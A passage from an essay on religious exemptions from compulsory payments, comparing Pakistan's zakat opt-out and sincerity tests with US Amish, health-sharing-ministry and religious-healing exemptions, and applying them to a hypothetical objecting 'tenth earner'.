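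More recent evidence supports this. In *Zakat Payments in Pakistan Exceed State Social Protection*, Gallien describes a 2024 telephone survey of 7,500 Sunni Pakistanis. The survey's researchers reported in Dawn that less than 2 per cent of those who gave zakat used the state fund, and that total giving exceeded the 576 billion rupees the government raised from excise duty. The 2 per cent may be too low, since people who don't know that their bank has deducted zakat can't report it. The World (2016), an American news programme, described janitors and messengers in that position, whose employers had made them open accounts and who didn't know how to avoid the levy. The richest Pakistanis could keep their wealth in land, factories and foreign accounts, and Gieraths pointed out that the ordinance left zakat on these voluntary. So an exemption meant to protect conscience helps people who understand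 banks and forms the most.

The survey and the deposit figures do not show how many people swear false declarations. Someone who has sworn one has no reason to withdraw money, so the lie would not appear in Choudhary and Limodio's data.

### Telling who is sincere

The Balochistan law allows anyone to ask the Federal Shariat Court whether a declaration is valid under the school its author claims to follow. Burger said American courts must avoid this kind of inquiry. It also tests whether a belief matches a school's teaching when it should test whether the belief is sincere. A liar who names the right school passes, while an honest believer with an unusual reading of his school's teaching may fail. American officials face a similar difficulty, since the Commissioner has to decide what a sect's established teachings are before excusing its members.

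Because Congress relied partly on cutoff dates, nobody can found a sect this year to escape Social Security tax, and nobody could have founded a ministry in 2014 to escape the insurance penalty. But the dates also exclude new groups whose beliefs are sincere. In *Determination Letter 202213009* (2022), the IRS refused tax-exempt status to a group that shared medical expenses. It considered the group's main activity too much like commercial insurance, whatever its religious motive, and also found that its members had not been sharing continuously since 1999. A Senate bill, the *Health Sharing Ministry Tax Parity Act* (2025), would remove that date requirement for tax purposes and stop treating ministries as health plans or insurance.

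Another method is to make the exemption unattractive to people who don't hold the belief. In 2018 Congress extended the exemption from the insurance requirement to members of sects who rely solely on religious healing. They have to attest that they received no medical services in the previous tax year, with exceptions such as vaccinations and necessary care for children. A devout member who broke a leg and went to hospital would fail this test, while a healthy 25-year-old member with no strong beliefs about medicine could pass it without any effort. The result depends at least as much on whether people have needed a doctor as on what they believe.

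### An exemption for the tenth earner

The tenth earner would not qualify for the Amish exemption, because she belongs to no sect and denies the duty to provide for others that the Amish take seriously. If the state instead excused anyone who swore to having no such duty, her oath would leave each household 2 short. The eighth earner would still have to pay, because he accepts the duty and could be excused only by lying.

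Requiring the tenth earner to give up benefits, as the Amish do, would do little to keep people from faking her objection. Most workers expect to draw a pension one day, so having to give it up discourages them from pretending to object. The tenth earner expects nothing from a fund for poor households, so signing away her claim to it would be little sacrifice.

Stevens's idea of an equivalent substitute is more promising. The state could excuse her if she gave the 10 directly to the households, or perhaps did work of the same value for them. This would make sense for someone who distrusts officials, like the Pakistanis who hand over their zakat in person, and it would leave the households no worse off. But the tenth earner objects to owing the households anything, so she would probably refuse.
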